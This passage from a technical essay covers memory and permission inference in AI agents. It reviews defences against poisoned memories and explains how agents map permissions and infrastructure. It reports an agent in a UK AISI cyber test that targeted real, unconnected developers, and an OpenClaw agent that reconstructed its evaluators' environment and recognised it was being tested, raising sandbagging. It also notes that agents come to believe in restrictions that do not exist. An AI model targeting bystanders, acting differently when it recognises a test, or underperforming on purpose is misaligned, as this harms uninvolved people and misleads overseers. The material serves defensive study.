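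Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose a defence that tracks the ancestry of each memory. Every entry has a digital signature from its writer, a timestamp, a trust level and a list of "parents", the memories that were in the model's context when it wrote the new one. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). Each parent *p* also has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 for its estimated influence on the new memory *c*. The system then calculates:

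$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

*P* is the set of parents, and the bracketed term equals 1 if the weight exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A new memory takes the level of its least trusted parent, ignoring parents whose weight doesn't exceed τ. Ouyang and Hou prove that untrusted content remains untrusted through any number of summaries if every link's weight exceeds the threshold. A gate blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted memories, but the agent can still use those memories to answer ordinary questions.

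The guarantee depends on the weights. In one test, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary, so the fifth link has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the system loses that connection and treats the memory as trusted, its default when no parent has enough influence. It also trusts a memory that the agent saves without recording its parent. Stricter settings close these gaps, but one of them also blocks legitimate actions based on a user's own reminders. The design assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the host computer, the signing keys or the model.

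Most of the evidence comes from scripted tests without a live language model. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and the full system stopped all three. In a small live test, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without the defence and in none with it. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate against the defended system runs from 0 to 16%.

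### PerMIT and shared memory

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restricts what the agent can read. It treats everything from outside as untrusted, including tool results. The model that plans and calls tools receives only opaque references to this material, while a second model with no tools searches the stored material. Before the planning model can read a stored value or pass it to a sensitive tool, the user or a verifying model must approve it after seeing the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

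The researchers prove two properties and have checked the proofs by computer for the single-user version. Action Integrity means that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that the gate approved for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs that have the same starting point and user input but may differ in their untrusted memories. In simplified notation:

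$$G_1 = G_2 \;\Rightarrow\; B_1 = B_2$$

*G* is the complete record of what the gate displayed and decided in a run, and *B* is the planning model's behaviour in that run. If two runs have the same *G*, they also have the same *B*, so hidden memories can affect the planning model's behaviour only through what the gate displayed and decided.

Both results assume that source labels are correct, displays are accurate and nobody alters stored blocks. An approved value can still be false because, in PerMIT, trust refers to provenance and authorization, not factual accuracy. Approval is also reusable and isn't limited to a period or purpose. If a user approves the host name `orders-db-prod-2` for a deployment tool in March, the approval still holds in June, even if the machine is used for something else by then.

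Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack enters memory through one tool call and becomes active in a later session. Without PerMIT, the attack success rate reached 80% for one model with an ordinary searchable memory. With PerMIT and a gate that accepted everything, attacks succeeded in 0 to 10% of cases, depending on the model, and none succeeded when language models served as verifiers. The researchers did not test attacks that adapt to the verifiers.

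PerMIT also covers memory shared between agents. An entry becomes available without further checks once enough users or agents have approved it. One experiment required ten approvals, and none of 12 planted instructions reached that threshold in communities of up to 90 agents. Approval by many agents is less useful for notes about permissions, because permissions depend on each agent's credentials. Ten agents with read-only credentials could all honestly confirm a note that production is read-only, and it would still mislead an eleventh whose credential can write.

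### Choosing what to keep

Neither defence fully preserves the 3 March record. MemLineage would store the time and origin of the note, but its fields do not include the credential that the tool used. A record designed for permissions could contain the following:

- **Observation:** an update to one row failed with "permission denied for table customers"
- **Date:** 3 March
- **Credential:** the label "token A", without the token itself
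- **Source:** a link to the step in the transcript
- **Check again:** after a month, or as soon as the credential or its access changes

The right expiry date for a remembered restriction depends on its cause. The code repository's rate limit required a 60-second wait, while an organisation-wide policy may last for years. Operators can estimate a sensible interval from how often permissions change. They can keep expired notes to prompt the agent to check before relying on them. Some form of revocation seems necessary, because *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that once earlier facts had reversed, stores that only added entries did worse than no memory at all, while revoking the contradicted entries maintained accuracy.

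NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends "secret injection", which hides passwords and keys from the agent. For example, a separate program can add the key to a request after the agent sends it. The agent then can't copy the key into its notes, but it also can't record which key it used unless the tool returns a harmless label such as "token A".

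NVIDIA also recommends managing the lifecycle of sandboxes so that they do not accumulate code, intellectual property or secrets. A sandbox left open for weeks can act as memory, because it may contain old logs, downloaded files and saved settings that the agent can read on its next task, even if someone has emptied the notes file. Operators who clear sandboxes regularly should first save any transcripts they want for checking the agent's notes somewhere the agent can't change them.

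People also need to be able to read and correct the memories an agent keeps. Azure SRE Agent has a page where users can inspect its session insights and a `#forget` command for removing facts they told it to remember. Microsoft advises customers to review their knowledge documents every quarter, but a wrong note about permissions could do a lot of harm before the next review.

### DeChant's four principles

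DeChant proposes four principles: people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, users should be able to add and delete them, memories should be detachable from the rest of the system, and agents should not edit them. He wrote before most of these designs appeared. The designs meet the first three principles better than the fourth.

Azure SRE Agent's notes are in ordinary language and easy to read, but DeChant wants memories to be *accurately* interpretable and to support questions such as "what was different this time?". Nobody could answer that question from "Production is read-only", so the link from a session insight to its conversation is more useful here than the insight's wording.

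Individual facts are easy to add and delete, but the agent may infer a deleted lesson again from its old records. In MemLineage, the log keeps a fingerprint of each deleted entry and adds a marker with the reason for the deletion. This makes it harder to delete entries secretly, but would not satisfy a user who wants no sign that an entry ever existed. Text files and external stores largely satisfy the detachability principle, since an operator can disconnect them without retraining the model.

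The fourth and most demanding principle is that an agent should not add, delete or change memories after they are created, though DeChant accepts that a system must edit a memory while creating it. He worries that an agent rewarded for its reported performance might find it easier to alter the record than to do better work. Azure SRE Agent breaks this rule whenever it merges or removes lines in its knowledge files. The maintenance agent also breaks it when it tidies its notes, and the resulting notes can be wrong even if the agent had no bad intention.

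NVIDIA's guidance has a similar rule that coding agents should never be able to modify their own configuration files, even with a user's approval. These files include standing instructions that can shape an agent's behaviour in later sessions. Microsoft's `overview.md` has much the same effect because it is included in every prompt, even though the agent writes the file itself.

If agents were completely banned from writing their own notes, someone else would have to correct every outdated permission. A more practical design would let the agent write interpretations of its tool results, while the surrounding program saved the original results where the agent couldn't alter them. The agent's notes would link to those results. Wang and colleagues' design comes closest to this, because it saves the attempts and discards the agent's conclusions. MemLineage lets an agent add conclusions but makes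 any later change visible.

### What a stolen memory store reveals

DeChant warns that companies and governments could seek access to agents' memories. A store that describes a computer system would also be valuable to a criminal. For example, Azure SRE Agent's suggested files include `architecture.md` for components and their connections, `auth.md` for login mechanisms, `deployment.md` for how changes reach live systems, and `team.md` for people, their roles and their expertise. The store can also include useful database queries and the order in which staff receive alerts.

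Without such a store, an intruder would have to discover much of this by trial and error, and failed attempts can alert defenders. The store also records the agent's past failures, so the intruder can avoid repeating them. A list of roles and colleagues would help someone impersonate an employee. The store doesn't grant access unless it contains working credentials, but it can show where to look for them. In Microsoft's example, a note says that certificates are in "Key Vault", its service for storing secrets. Outdated or wrong notes make the stolen store less useful, though the thief may not know which ones they are.

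The defences against planted memories do little against theft. MemLineage's signatures make changes to entries detectable, but Ouyang and Hou leave confidentiality to other measures, such as encryption. PerMIT can stop an agent from sending unapproved stored values to an outside address, but it does not stop someone from copying the store directly. Operators can limit the damage by encrypting the store, keeping credentials out of it and deleting descriptions of systems the agent no longer works on.

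## Working out permission rules from past successes and denials

If the maintenance agent keeps dated records with credential labels, it can combine them to work out its permissions. The simplest method is to start with every possible policy and eliminate those that are inconsistent with the records. A policy here is a set of permitted action-resource pairs, such as "read, production". Each credential has its own policy, so we assume that the agent has used token A throughout.

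The invented company has four resources (the code repository, the staging database, the production database and the billing service). Each has three possible actions (read, write and delete), which makes 12 resource-action pairs. A policy includes or omits each pair, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible policies.

When the address correction failed, the agent couldn't tell whether it lacked permission to read the customers table or to write to it. The error rules out only the policies that permit both, leaving 3,072 of the 4,096. The following week, the agent successfully looks up a customer in the same table. This rules out every policy without read access to production, and none of the 1,024 that remain permits writing there. If nobody changed the permissions in between, the agent can conclude that the correction failed because it lacked write permission.

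By the end of its third week, the agent has five distinct observations. The table shows how many policies remain possible after each is added. The last column relies on an extra assumption, explained below.

| Observation | What happened | Policies left, any combination | Policies left, nested permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 4,096 | 256 |
| Production read allowed | The agent looked up a customer | 2,048 | 192 |
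| Production write denied | The address correction failed | 1,024 | 64 |
| Repository write allowed | A code change went through after the rate limit expired | 512 | 32 |
| Staging delete allowed | The agent deleted the test orders | 256 | 8 |
| Billing read denied | A request for the list of invoices returned a 403 that named a missing role | 128 | 2 |

The earlier 404 from the billing service isn't included as evidence because a missing invoice would explain it as well as a denied permission would. Repeated observations don't count either, since a second successful deletion in staging doesn't rule out any permission rule that the first one didn't.

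Treating each system as a single resource keeps the numbers small. A production database with 20 tables and separate permissions for each would have 60 pairs and over a billion billion possible policies. Five observations would barely reduce them.

### What the nesting assumption adds

Many systems arrange permissions in levels, so that an account with write access can also read, and one with delete access can do all three. Each resource then has four possible levels (none, read, write or delete), and four resources give 4⁴ = 256 policies. Only two of these are consistent with the same five observations. Both give the agent read access to production, delete access to staging and no access to billing. They differ only in whether the agent can delete from the repository.

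The gain comes entirely from the nesting assumption. Seven of the 12 pairs are untested, so 2⁷ = 128 policies remain possible without it. The assumption determines six of the seven. For example, the agent has never tried to delete anything in production, but if it can't write there, the assumption implies that it can't delete there either.

The assumption fails for a write-only resource. For example, the billing service might let the agent's account submit usage records but not read invoices, so that a program can report charges without seeing customers' bills. When the agent finds that it can't read, it concludes that it has no access at all. The true policy was not among the 256 candidates, so the agent can't find it by elimination. Successfully submitting a record would rule out every remaining candidate and show that either an assumption was wrong or a permission had changed, but the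 agent is unlikely to try while it believes it has no access.

### Ambiguous errors

Elimination needs clear answers, and tools often return something vaguer. Suppose a ticket asks the agent to delete an abandoned branch (a separate line of changes) from the repository, and the tool returns only "request failed". The system may forbid the deletion, or the server may be down. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is forbidden (*F*) after a failure (*E*):

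$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

Suppose the agent starts with a 30% probability that the action is forbidden, and the server is down 5% of the time. A forbidden action always fails, and a permitted one fails only during an outage. After one failure, the probability that the action is forbidden is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70), or about 90%. If a second attempt also fails, and its outcome is independent of the first, the 0.05 becomes 0.05² and the probability rises to about 99%.

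The second step depends on the two failures being independent. If the agent retries after ten seconds, an outage that caused the first failure is almost certainly still going on. The retry would then fail whether or not the action was forbidden, so the probability that it is forbidden stays at about 90%, and a hundred more retries in the same minute would hardly change it. If 80% of outages lasted until the retry, the second failure would raise the probability only to about 91%. A retry the next day is much more informative. So is a different request to the same server, because if the agent can read the repository at that moment, a general outage isn't causing the failure.

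An agent in a later session therefore can't tell from the note "branch deletion failed twice" whether 90% or 99% is closer, because the note leaves out the times of the two attempts.

The result also depends on the starting figures. If the agent begins with only a 5% probability that the action is forbidden, one failure raises it to about 51%. If expired keys, typing errors and other harmless causes make permitted actions fail 20% of the time, one failure raises the original 30% probability to only 68%.

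### Old observations

Both methods so far assume that permissions stay the same. If a permission has a 2% chance of changing in any week, and the weeks are independent, the probability that it has not changed after *t* weeks is:

$$P(\text{unchanged}) = 0.98^{t}$$

After 26 weeks, the chance that the permission has not changed is about 59%. The agent's belief is somewhat more likely to be correct, because the permission may have changed and then changed back. If every change reverses the permission, the chance that the belief is correct is about 67%. To stay at least 90% sure that a permission has not changed, the agent would have to check it about every five weeks.

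The agent's whole map of permissions is more likely to be out of date than any one entry. If its five observations go out of date independently, the probability that all five are still current after 26 weeks is about 7%. But administrators often change several permissions at once, for instance when they replace a role. This makes it more likely that the whole map is still current, but also more likely that several entries are wrong at the same time.

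The 2% is an illustration, and operators could estimate the real rate from their change logs. The agent can't do the calculation for an undated note such as "production is read-only". A six-month-old denial makes policies with write access to production less likely, but the agent shouldn't rule them out permanently. A recent successful write there should count for more than the denial.

### Angluin's results on learning from queries

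Computer scientists have studied this kind of inference since at least the 1980s. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) considers a learner that wants to identify an unknown set from a list of candidates by asking a reliable source questions. In a "membership query", the learner picks one item and learns whether it is in the set. A tool call with a clear outcome is a membership query about the agent's policy, where the item is an action paired with a resource.

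A membership query returns one bit, a yes or a no. When any combination of permissions is possible, every answer in the table halves the list of possible policies. When permissions are nested, a more surprising answer rules out more policies. Most nested policies allow some access to production, so the successful lookup there removes only a quarter of them, but few allow deletion in staging, so the successful deletion removes three quarters.

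Angluin also describes "equivalence queries", in which the learner proposes a complete set and the source either confirms it or returns a counterexample. An administrator who reviews the agent's system map and points out a mistake is answering an equivalence query. An efficient strategy is to propose a set containing every item that appears in more than half of the remaining candidate sets, even if the proposed set is not a candidate. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those candidates, so finding the right one among *N* candidates takes at most about log₂ *N* proposals, or 12 for the full list of 4,096 policies and eight for the 256 nested ones.

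Other cases are much harder. Suppose an agent knows only that its credential opens exactly one of 1,000 folders. Each denial rules out only one folder, so finding the right one can take 999 queries. Denials are therefore least informative in systems that forbid almost everything. Equivalence queries don't help if the agent can propose only one of the candidates. Angluin proves that the worst case is still *N* − 1 queries for *N* candidates. If the agent can propose any set of folders, it can propose that the credential opens none, and the counterexample will be the right folder.

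If nobody can check a complete map of the permissions, the learner can test it on random requests instead. A map that is wrong about more than 5% of an agent's requests has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 random tests, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. The agent's next 59 tool calls could serve as the test if they were a random sample of its future work. However, the test can miss errors about rare requests. The map could pass and still be wrong about every deletion in production if tickets almost never call for one.

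*Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) surveys several measures of how many queries a class of sets requires. One, the "teaching dimension", is based on the number of well-chosen examples needed to single out one set from the rest. With nested permissions, six examples would single out the maintenance agent's true policy: two each for the repository and production, which have intermediate levels, and one each for staging and billing. The agent has five of these and is missing only the failed deletion in the repository. Without nesting, it would need all 12 examples.

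Unlike Angluin's learner, the maintenance agent does not get to choose its queries, because its tickets determine which calls it makes. It could settle the last question about the repository by deleting something, but that would be overreach unless a ticket called for it.

### How much grouping saves

Zhang and Fong (2024), in *Quantifying Policy Administration Cost in an Active Learning Framework*, calculate how many fewer decisions are needed when users and devices fall into groups whose members all have the same access. Their learner is a human administrator who must decide who can do what as new users and devices join an organisation. With *n* users and devices and *k* types of access, deciding every case separately takes *kn*² decisions. With *m* groups, the administrator needs at most *k* + (*n* − 1)(*m* − 1). For 100 users and devices, three types of access and five groups, that means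 at most 399 decisions instead of 30,000.

The saving comes from assuming that each newcomer belongs to a known group until an error shows otherwise. The administrator could make at most 2,412 errors in this example, by Zhang and Fong's upper bound. These errors occur only when a newcomer belongs to a group the administrator hasn't seen before. If all five groups are equally common, the administrator needs about 11 arrivals on average to meet at least one member of each, however large the organisation becomes.

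An agent can use the same shortcut, for example by assuming that a second production database has the same restrictions as the first. But it is less likely to discover its mistakes than the administrator in Zhang and Fong's model, who receives a full list of the access that the policy wrongly grants or denies after each revision. An agent that wrongly believes it has a permission finds out when a call fails, but if it wrongly believes that it lacks one, it usually makes no call and receives no correction. Over time, this should bias remembered maps towards restrictions that don't exist, such as the maintenance agent's rule "never write to production".

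### Learning access policies from a system's decisions

Researchers have also reconstructed real policies from permit and deny decisions alone, partly because access policies are often poorly documented. *Mining And Black-Box Learning Of Relationship-Based Access Control Policies* (Iyer, 2023) states that most systems have no clearly documented access policy, and that the controls a system enforces may not match the documentation that exists.

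In *Learning Relationship-Based Access Control Policies from Black-Box Systems*, Iyer and Masoumzadeh (2022) study policies that grant access through chains of relationships. In their medical example, patients can see their own records, doctors can see the records of patients they treat, and nurses can see the records of patients whose doctors they assist. The learning algorithm is given everyone's relationships but not the chains that grant access. It submits requests, observes the decisions and builds a finite automaton, a machine that reads a chain one link at a time and accepts or rejects it. A separate component then looks for counterexamples to the automaton, as in Angluin's equivalence queries.

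Successes are harder to interpret than denials in this setting. In the example, Daniel, a nurse, can see Bob's record. He assists Eve, who is Bob's doctor, and Carol, who assists Bob at work. Only the chain through Eve grants access, but the successful request does not show which chain did. A denial would have ruled out both, because the request succeeds if either chain grants access. A denial can therefore be better evidence of the rules, even though a success is usually better evidence of what an account can do.

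Iyer and Masoumzadeh tested their method on a simulated health records system and on Elgg, an open-source social network.

| System | Requests to test every user and record or post | Requests with their method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 240,000 | 40,862 | Learned the exact policy |
| Elgg | 235,200 | 15,670 | Missed one of five rules |

The missing rule lets users see a comment on someone else's post only if they are friends with both the post's owner and the commenter. The learner could represent only single chains, but this rule requires two at once. As with the write-only billing service, the correct policy was not among the candidates. The learned policy was too strict, but it never granted access that Elgg denied.

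These counts cover only the learning phase. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers let the component that looks for counterexamples check every possible request, which would take considerable resources in practice. Their proof that the method finds the correct policy also assumes that the map of relationships is accurate, that every rule is the only explanation for at least one successful request, and that each chain that does not grant access either never occurs or leads to at least one denial. In a real web application, someone would first have to gather the relationships and access data, a problem that *Towards Automated Learning of Access Control Policies* (Iyer and Masoumzadeh, 2023) takes up separately.

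An agent's record from ordinary work meets few of these conditions. It contains perhaps a few hundred requests, which depend on the tickets the agent was given, and many have unclear outcomes. The method is better suited to an organisation that wants to audit its own system and can run tens of thousands of test requests.

### What a set of answers discloses

The same reasoning matters to the people who run a system, because each answer may disclose something about a policy they want to keep confidential. Becker (2012), in *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems*, gives a precise definition of disclosure. Two policies *A* and *A′* are equivalent to an observer, written *A* ≡ *A′*, if the parts that the observer can see are the same and both give the same answers to all the requests the observer can make. A property Φ of the policy is "detectable" in *A* if:

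$$\text{for every policy } A',\quad A' \equiv A \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(A')$$

A property is "detectable" if it holds in every policy left after elimination, and "opaque" otherwise. The maintenance agent's five observations and the nesting assumption make it detectable that the agent can't write to production. Whether it can delete in the repository is opaque, because the two remaining policies differ on that point.

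Becker points out that detectability requires certainty. After two independent failures to delete the branch, the agent could be 99% sure that the system forbids deletion, but the restriction would still be opaque because an outage could explain both failures. Operators who prove that a fact is opaque have therefore shown only that observers can't be certain of it.

Becker studies services that combine their own rules with credentials the requester submits, which can contain statements and conditions. By comparing answers to related requests, a requester may learn confidential facts that none of the requests mentions. An ordinary agent has less opportunity to do this because an API key contains no conditions for the service to evaluate.

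Even specialists can read too much into a single answer. In an example from earlier research, one successful request supposedly revealed that a service's records listed a man called Bob as a secret agent. Becker shows that the request could have succeeded for another reason, which only a second answer, combined with the first, would rule out.

A stricter standard, "non-interference", would require that the answers not depend on confidential facts. Becker considers this too restrictive. For example, a hospital may let patients read an entry in their records unless it contains confidential information about someone else. The decision has to depend on that information, but a patient who is denied access may learn almost nothing, because there could be several other reasons for the denial. A detailed explanation could reveal more, which is a concern when designing denial messages.

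Becker also proposes a change to one policy language, under which whoever issues a fact must agree before another party's rules can rely on it. He proves that a fact then stays opaque under three conditions:

- The observer can't ask about the fact directly.
- The observer holds no statement from the fact's issuer that involves it.
- The issuer has not agreed to share the fact with the source of any credential that the observer submits.

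Becker's inference rules can prove that a set of answers discloses information, but he leaves open whether they detect every disclosure. *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems* (Becker and Koleini, 2011) presents a complete procedure for checking that a given set of requests can't reveal a confidential fact.

Many papers also study opacity in systems that move between states over time. *Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (2026) describes one form of opacity as a requirement that an observer "always not know" something, and notes that most of this work assumes the observer watches without interacting. That assumption fits someone reading an agent's logs better than it fits the agent, whose calls can change the system.

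### Permissions and intentions

All these methods recover what a system enforces. In Kanchi's notation, the agent can use them to infer *P*, the actions that the system permits, but can learn very little about *D*, the actions that the agent's instructions assign. Two companies could have identical access rules, but one might want its agent to clear out old data in staging while the other wants it to leave everything alone. Every call would have the same result at both companies, so the difference between them is what Becker calls opaque, however many calls the agent makes.

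Even a complete and correct map of the invented company's permissions would show the authorized address correction as blocked and the unauthorized deletion of the other team's table as allowed.

Denials are only weak evidence of intentions. The 403 from the billing service doesn't show whether the company wants to keep the agent away from invoices or never considered whether it should have access, and an administrator might grant access as soon as someone asked.

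Learning what people want to allow requires answers from people, though the mathematics can stay much the same. Zhang and Fong's administrator also learns a policy from yes-or-no answers, but those answers come from deliberation about who should have access, and colleagues and experts can supply corrections. *Policy by Example* (2017) describes an algorithm that predicts a user's decisions from the most similar cases the user has labelled, partly because this makes its predictions easy to explain to the user. It also helps users find and correct mistakes in their labels, since people sometimes get their own policy wrong.

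## Working out the infrastructure from paths, names and settings

The maintenance agent's system map also includes the machines, services, projects and people behind the permission rules, and how they depend on one another. The agent can work this out without being given a diagram, by connecting traces that share a name.

Take the code change that went through after the repository's rate limit expired. It was a small correction to the configuration file of a program called `order-import`, and the file contains these settings:

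```
source_host: orders-db-prod-2
target: staging
billing_api_url:
```

The agent has seen two of these names before. The folder `order-import` was part of the log path returned by the staging deletion, and the host name `orders-db-prod-2` was in an error from the production database. If the agent recorded both strings exactly in its notes from those sessions, it can now connect a path, a host and a configuration file. It couldn't do this from a vaguer note, such as "found an import log".

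The connections form a graph, which is a set of items with links between some of them. Most of the links are guesses.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Production database and `orders-db-prod-2` | An error from the database contained the host name | Well supported, though a proxy could have produced the error |
| `order-import` and `orders-db-prod-2` | The configuration file gives the host as the source | The setting is certain, but it is a guess that the program still uses it |
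| `order-import` and the staging database | The file gives staging as the target, and the log path contains both names | A guess with two traces behind it |
| The log file and `order-import` | The path contains a folder with the program's name | A guess, because the folder could hold an old copy |
| priya and `order-import` | The folder is inside priya's home folder | A guess, and weaker as evidence of who runs the program now |
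| `order-import` and the billing service | The file contains a blank billing setting | A weak guess |

The links lead from the production database, through its host and the import program, to staging. Someone is probably copying live orders into staging, so some of the "test" orders there belong to real customers. If so, anyone who can read staging could read those customers' details. No single trace contains this conclusion, and it may be wrong, since the program could remove names and addresses before the orders reach staging.

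### How much a shared name proves

A match is good evidence of a connection only if the shared name is rare. In terms of odds:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{same project})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different projects})}$$

Suppose two traces have a 1% chance of belonging to the same project, and traces from the same project always share its name. If only one unrelated trace in 5,000 contains `order-import`, a match on that name raises the probability to about 98%. If one in five unrelated traces contains `staging`, a match on that word raises the probability to only about 5%.

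Chance matches also become more common as memory grows, so the agent has many more false links to reject as well as more real ones to find. An agent with 200 stored traces can compare 19,900 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 1,000 matches by accident, the agent will find about 20 false links, and doubling the number of traces roughly quadruples that number.

A conclusion that depends on several uncertain inferences is less certain than any one of them. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the configuration file is current, 90% sure that the program has run with those settings, and 50% sure that it leaves customers' details in. If each figure assumes that the earlier claims are true, the probability that staging contains real customer details is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%.

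An agent made a false link of this kind in July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent was working through a simulated company network and searched the open internet for anything connected to the exercise. It found a developer's software repository whose name matched a keyword from the exercise's theme. That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched an entry in the agent's DNS cache, a temporary record of network names that a computer has looked up. Neither developer was connected to AISI or the test, but the agent treated both as targets.

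Both matches were real, but neither was evidence of anything. An agent that searches the whole internet for one keyword compares it with a huge number of names. If the keyword appeared by chance in one repository name in a million, a hundred million repositories would give about a hundred matches. A DNS cache is also generally poor corroboration, because an agent's own searches can add entries to it.

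iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent reasoning, correctly, that GitHub, the website that hosts the repositories, was probably "genuinely real". The agent still appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

### The aggregation problem

Database security researchers studied a similar difficulty, called the aggregation problem, in the 1980s while designing databases to hold both secret and unclassified information. The problem arises when a collection of facts is more sensitive than any of the facts in it. A standard example is the telephone directory of an intelligence agency. One employee's number may be harmless, but the full directory could show the agency's size and structure.

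Hinke (1988), in *Inference Aggregation Detection in Database Management Systems*, treated part of the problem as a graph search. If the direct connection between two items is secret, a designer can look for a second path between them made of facts users are allowed to see. The maintenance agent finds such a path between production and staging. The company could run the same search on its logs and configuration files before giving an agent access to them.

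Lunt (1989), in *Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies*, argued that people were using one name for different problems. Sometimes the sensitive fact is a particular association, such as which employee works on which project, and a designer can protect it directly. At the invented company, the designer could move `source_host` out of the configuration file into a store that the agent can't read. The telephone directory is harder to protect because it is sensitive only when someone sees many entries. There is no particular entry to hide, and any limit on how many entries a person may see is somewhat arbitrary.

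A limit on quantity also requires the system to track what each person has already seen. Brewer and Nash (1989) proposed a rule of this type for conflicts of interest in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. A consultant may start with any bank's files, but after opening them may not open those of a competing bank. Applying such a rule to an agent would mean counting everything in its notes and in any memory it shares with other agents. Resetting the count would be easier to justify for an agent than for a consultant, because an operator can erase the agent's memory.

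Restricting names doesn't prevent all aggregation, because timing can also connect traces. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a group of machines and keeps audit logs of when each program starts, fails or gets more capacity. If two agents repeatedly restart together, one probably depends on the other, even if no log mentions a connection. The paper also warns that graphics processor use can show which agents are active and when. It doesn't measure how often anyone exploits these risks. An agent learns almost nothing from a single restart, so this type of inference depends heavily on remembering many events and their times.

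### AISI's OpenClaw experiment

The most direct evidence of what an agent can piece together comes from another AISI test, which used OpenClaw. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as an agent that can extend itself by installing add-ons from a marketplace or changing its own code. It can run commands and work with a user's files, email, calendar and online accounts. By May 2026, five months after its first code release, it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub, the sixth most of any project on the site, though a star is closer to a bookmark than to a record of use.

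OpenClaw also has a file, `TOOLS.md`, that could serve as a system map. According to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw* (2026), it contains technical details of the agent's environment, such as the names of machines the agent can log in to remotely.

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (April 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers placed OpenClaw in a sandbox on their research platform. At first they blocked all access to outside networks, except for internal proxies that let the agent reach language models. They then prompted the agent to explore its environment with its tools and learn as much as it could about how and why it had been deployed.

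| What the agent worked out | The traces it used |
|---|---|
| The organisation was AISI | Domain names in the network settings and in certificates, which servers use to prove their identity |
| The full name of an AISI employee who was operating the system | A username in the DNS settings |
| The cloud provider and the specific hardware | Hardware identifiers and version strings |
| How AISI routes and authenticates requests to language models | The agent's own configuration files |
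| A timeline of AISI's research themes | Over a thousand names of fine-tuned models (models that someone has trained further for a particular purpose) |

These findings required very different amounts of inference. The agent could read the organisation's name almost directly from the settings. It may have had to guess the employee's name if the username was an initial and a surname, but could have simply read it if the username was a full name with a dot in the middle. The routing was harder because the agent had to work out how several components fit together. The agent reconstructed only a portion of AISI's cloud infrastructure, though AISI calls the reconstruction detailed.

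As with the telephone directory, the model names revealed more together than separately. One name might show that somebody once ran an experiment on some topic, but a thousand of them showed what the institute had studied and in what order. AISI confirms that this research timeline was accurate. All the names came from a single request, so the agent needed no memory of earlier sessions to combine them. The simplest protection would be for the service to list only the models the agent needs, which would also shorten the tool result.

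AISI tried to harden the sandbox after each round of prompting. For example, it added a proxy to conceal its internal addresses and gave the agent dummy keys and addresses in place of real ones. The agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. Hiding one clue does little when several others reveal the same fact, and the people who run a system may not know about all of them.

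AISI's summary omits the number of runs and rounds, the language model behind the agent, and whether the agent kept anything from one round to the next. The missing detail about memory matters most for the hardening results, because an agent with notes from the previous round would only have to confirm the organisation's name, which is much easier than discovering it. If the agent did keep notes, the later rounds would be weaker evidence that an agent new to a hardened sandbox can identify the sandbox's owner.

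The experiment also can't show how agents behave when nobody asks them to investigate. AISI told this agent to find out everything it could, and the agent spent all its effort on that. The result is best read as showing how much an agent could learn from the traces in one real sandbox. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) has the same limit. It ran 205 attack-style tests on OpenClaw and similar agents and found that the most common weakness was in reconnaissance and discovery. Its discovery tests tell the agent to probe the system and its network, so they measure whether the agent complies.

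AISI gives two reasons why the result still matters. First, many of its evaluations need outside services, such as documentation sites and code repositories, and an agent could include what it has learned in a request to one of them. It could do this because of its own reasoning or a prompt injection, an instruction that an outsider hides in content the agent reads. Second, an agent that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and could deliberately underperform to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

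Defenders can use the same skill. In July 2026, AISI published a case study in which its engineers used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their own research platform. If an agent lists what it has worked out and the trace behind each item, defenders have a fairly good list of things to remove.

### Emptiness as a signal

In the OpenClaw experiment, the agent also worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, based on the nature of its deployment and what it already knew about AISI's work. AISI points out that removing every identifying detail may not prevent this, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test. A computer in real use usually has old files, half-finished projects and a command history.

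The strength of this signal depends on what ordinary deployments look like. Suppose 10% of an agent's sessions are tests, and 60% of tests and 5% of real sessions take place in a nearly empty environment. An agent that finds its environment nearly empty should then put the probability of a test at about 57%. If 30% of real sessions took place in a nearly empty environment, the probability would be only about 18%. Companies that give their agents a clean, temporary sandbox for each task therefore make tests harder to recognise, whether or not they intend to.

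Evaluators could instead fill the sandbox with invented projects and colleagues. These details have to be consistent, because an agent that combines traces can also notice when they don't match. For example, a log that mentions a host missing from every configuration file might look staged, although real systems contain many such leftovers. Invented details would at least keep the evaluator's own staff and infrastructure out of the agent's reach, as long as no real ones remained in the sandbox.

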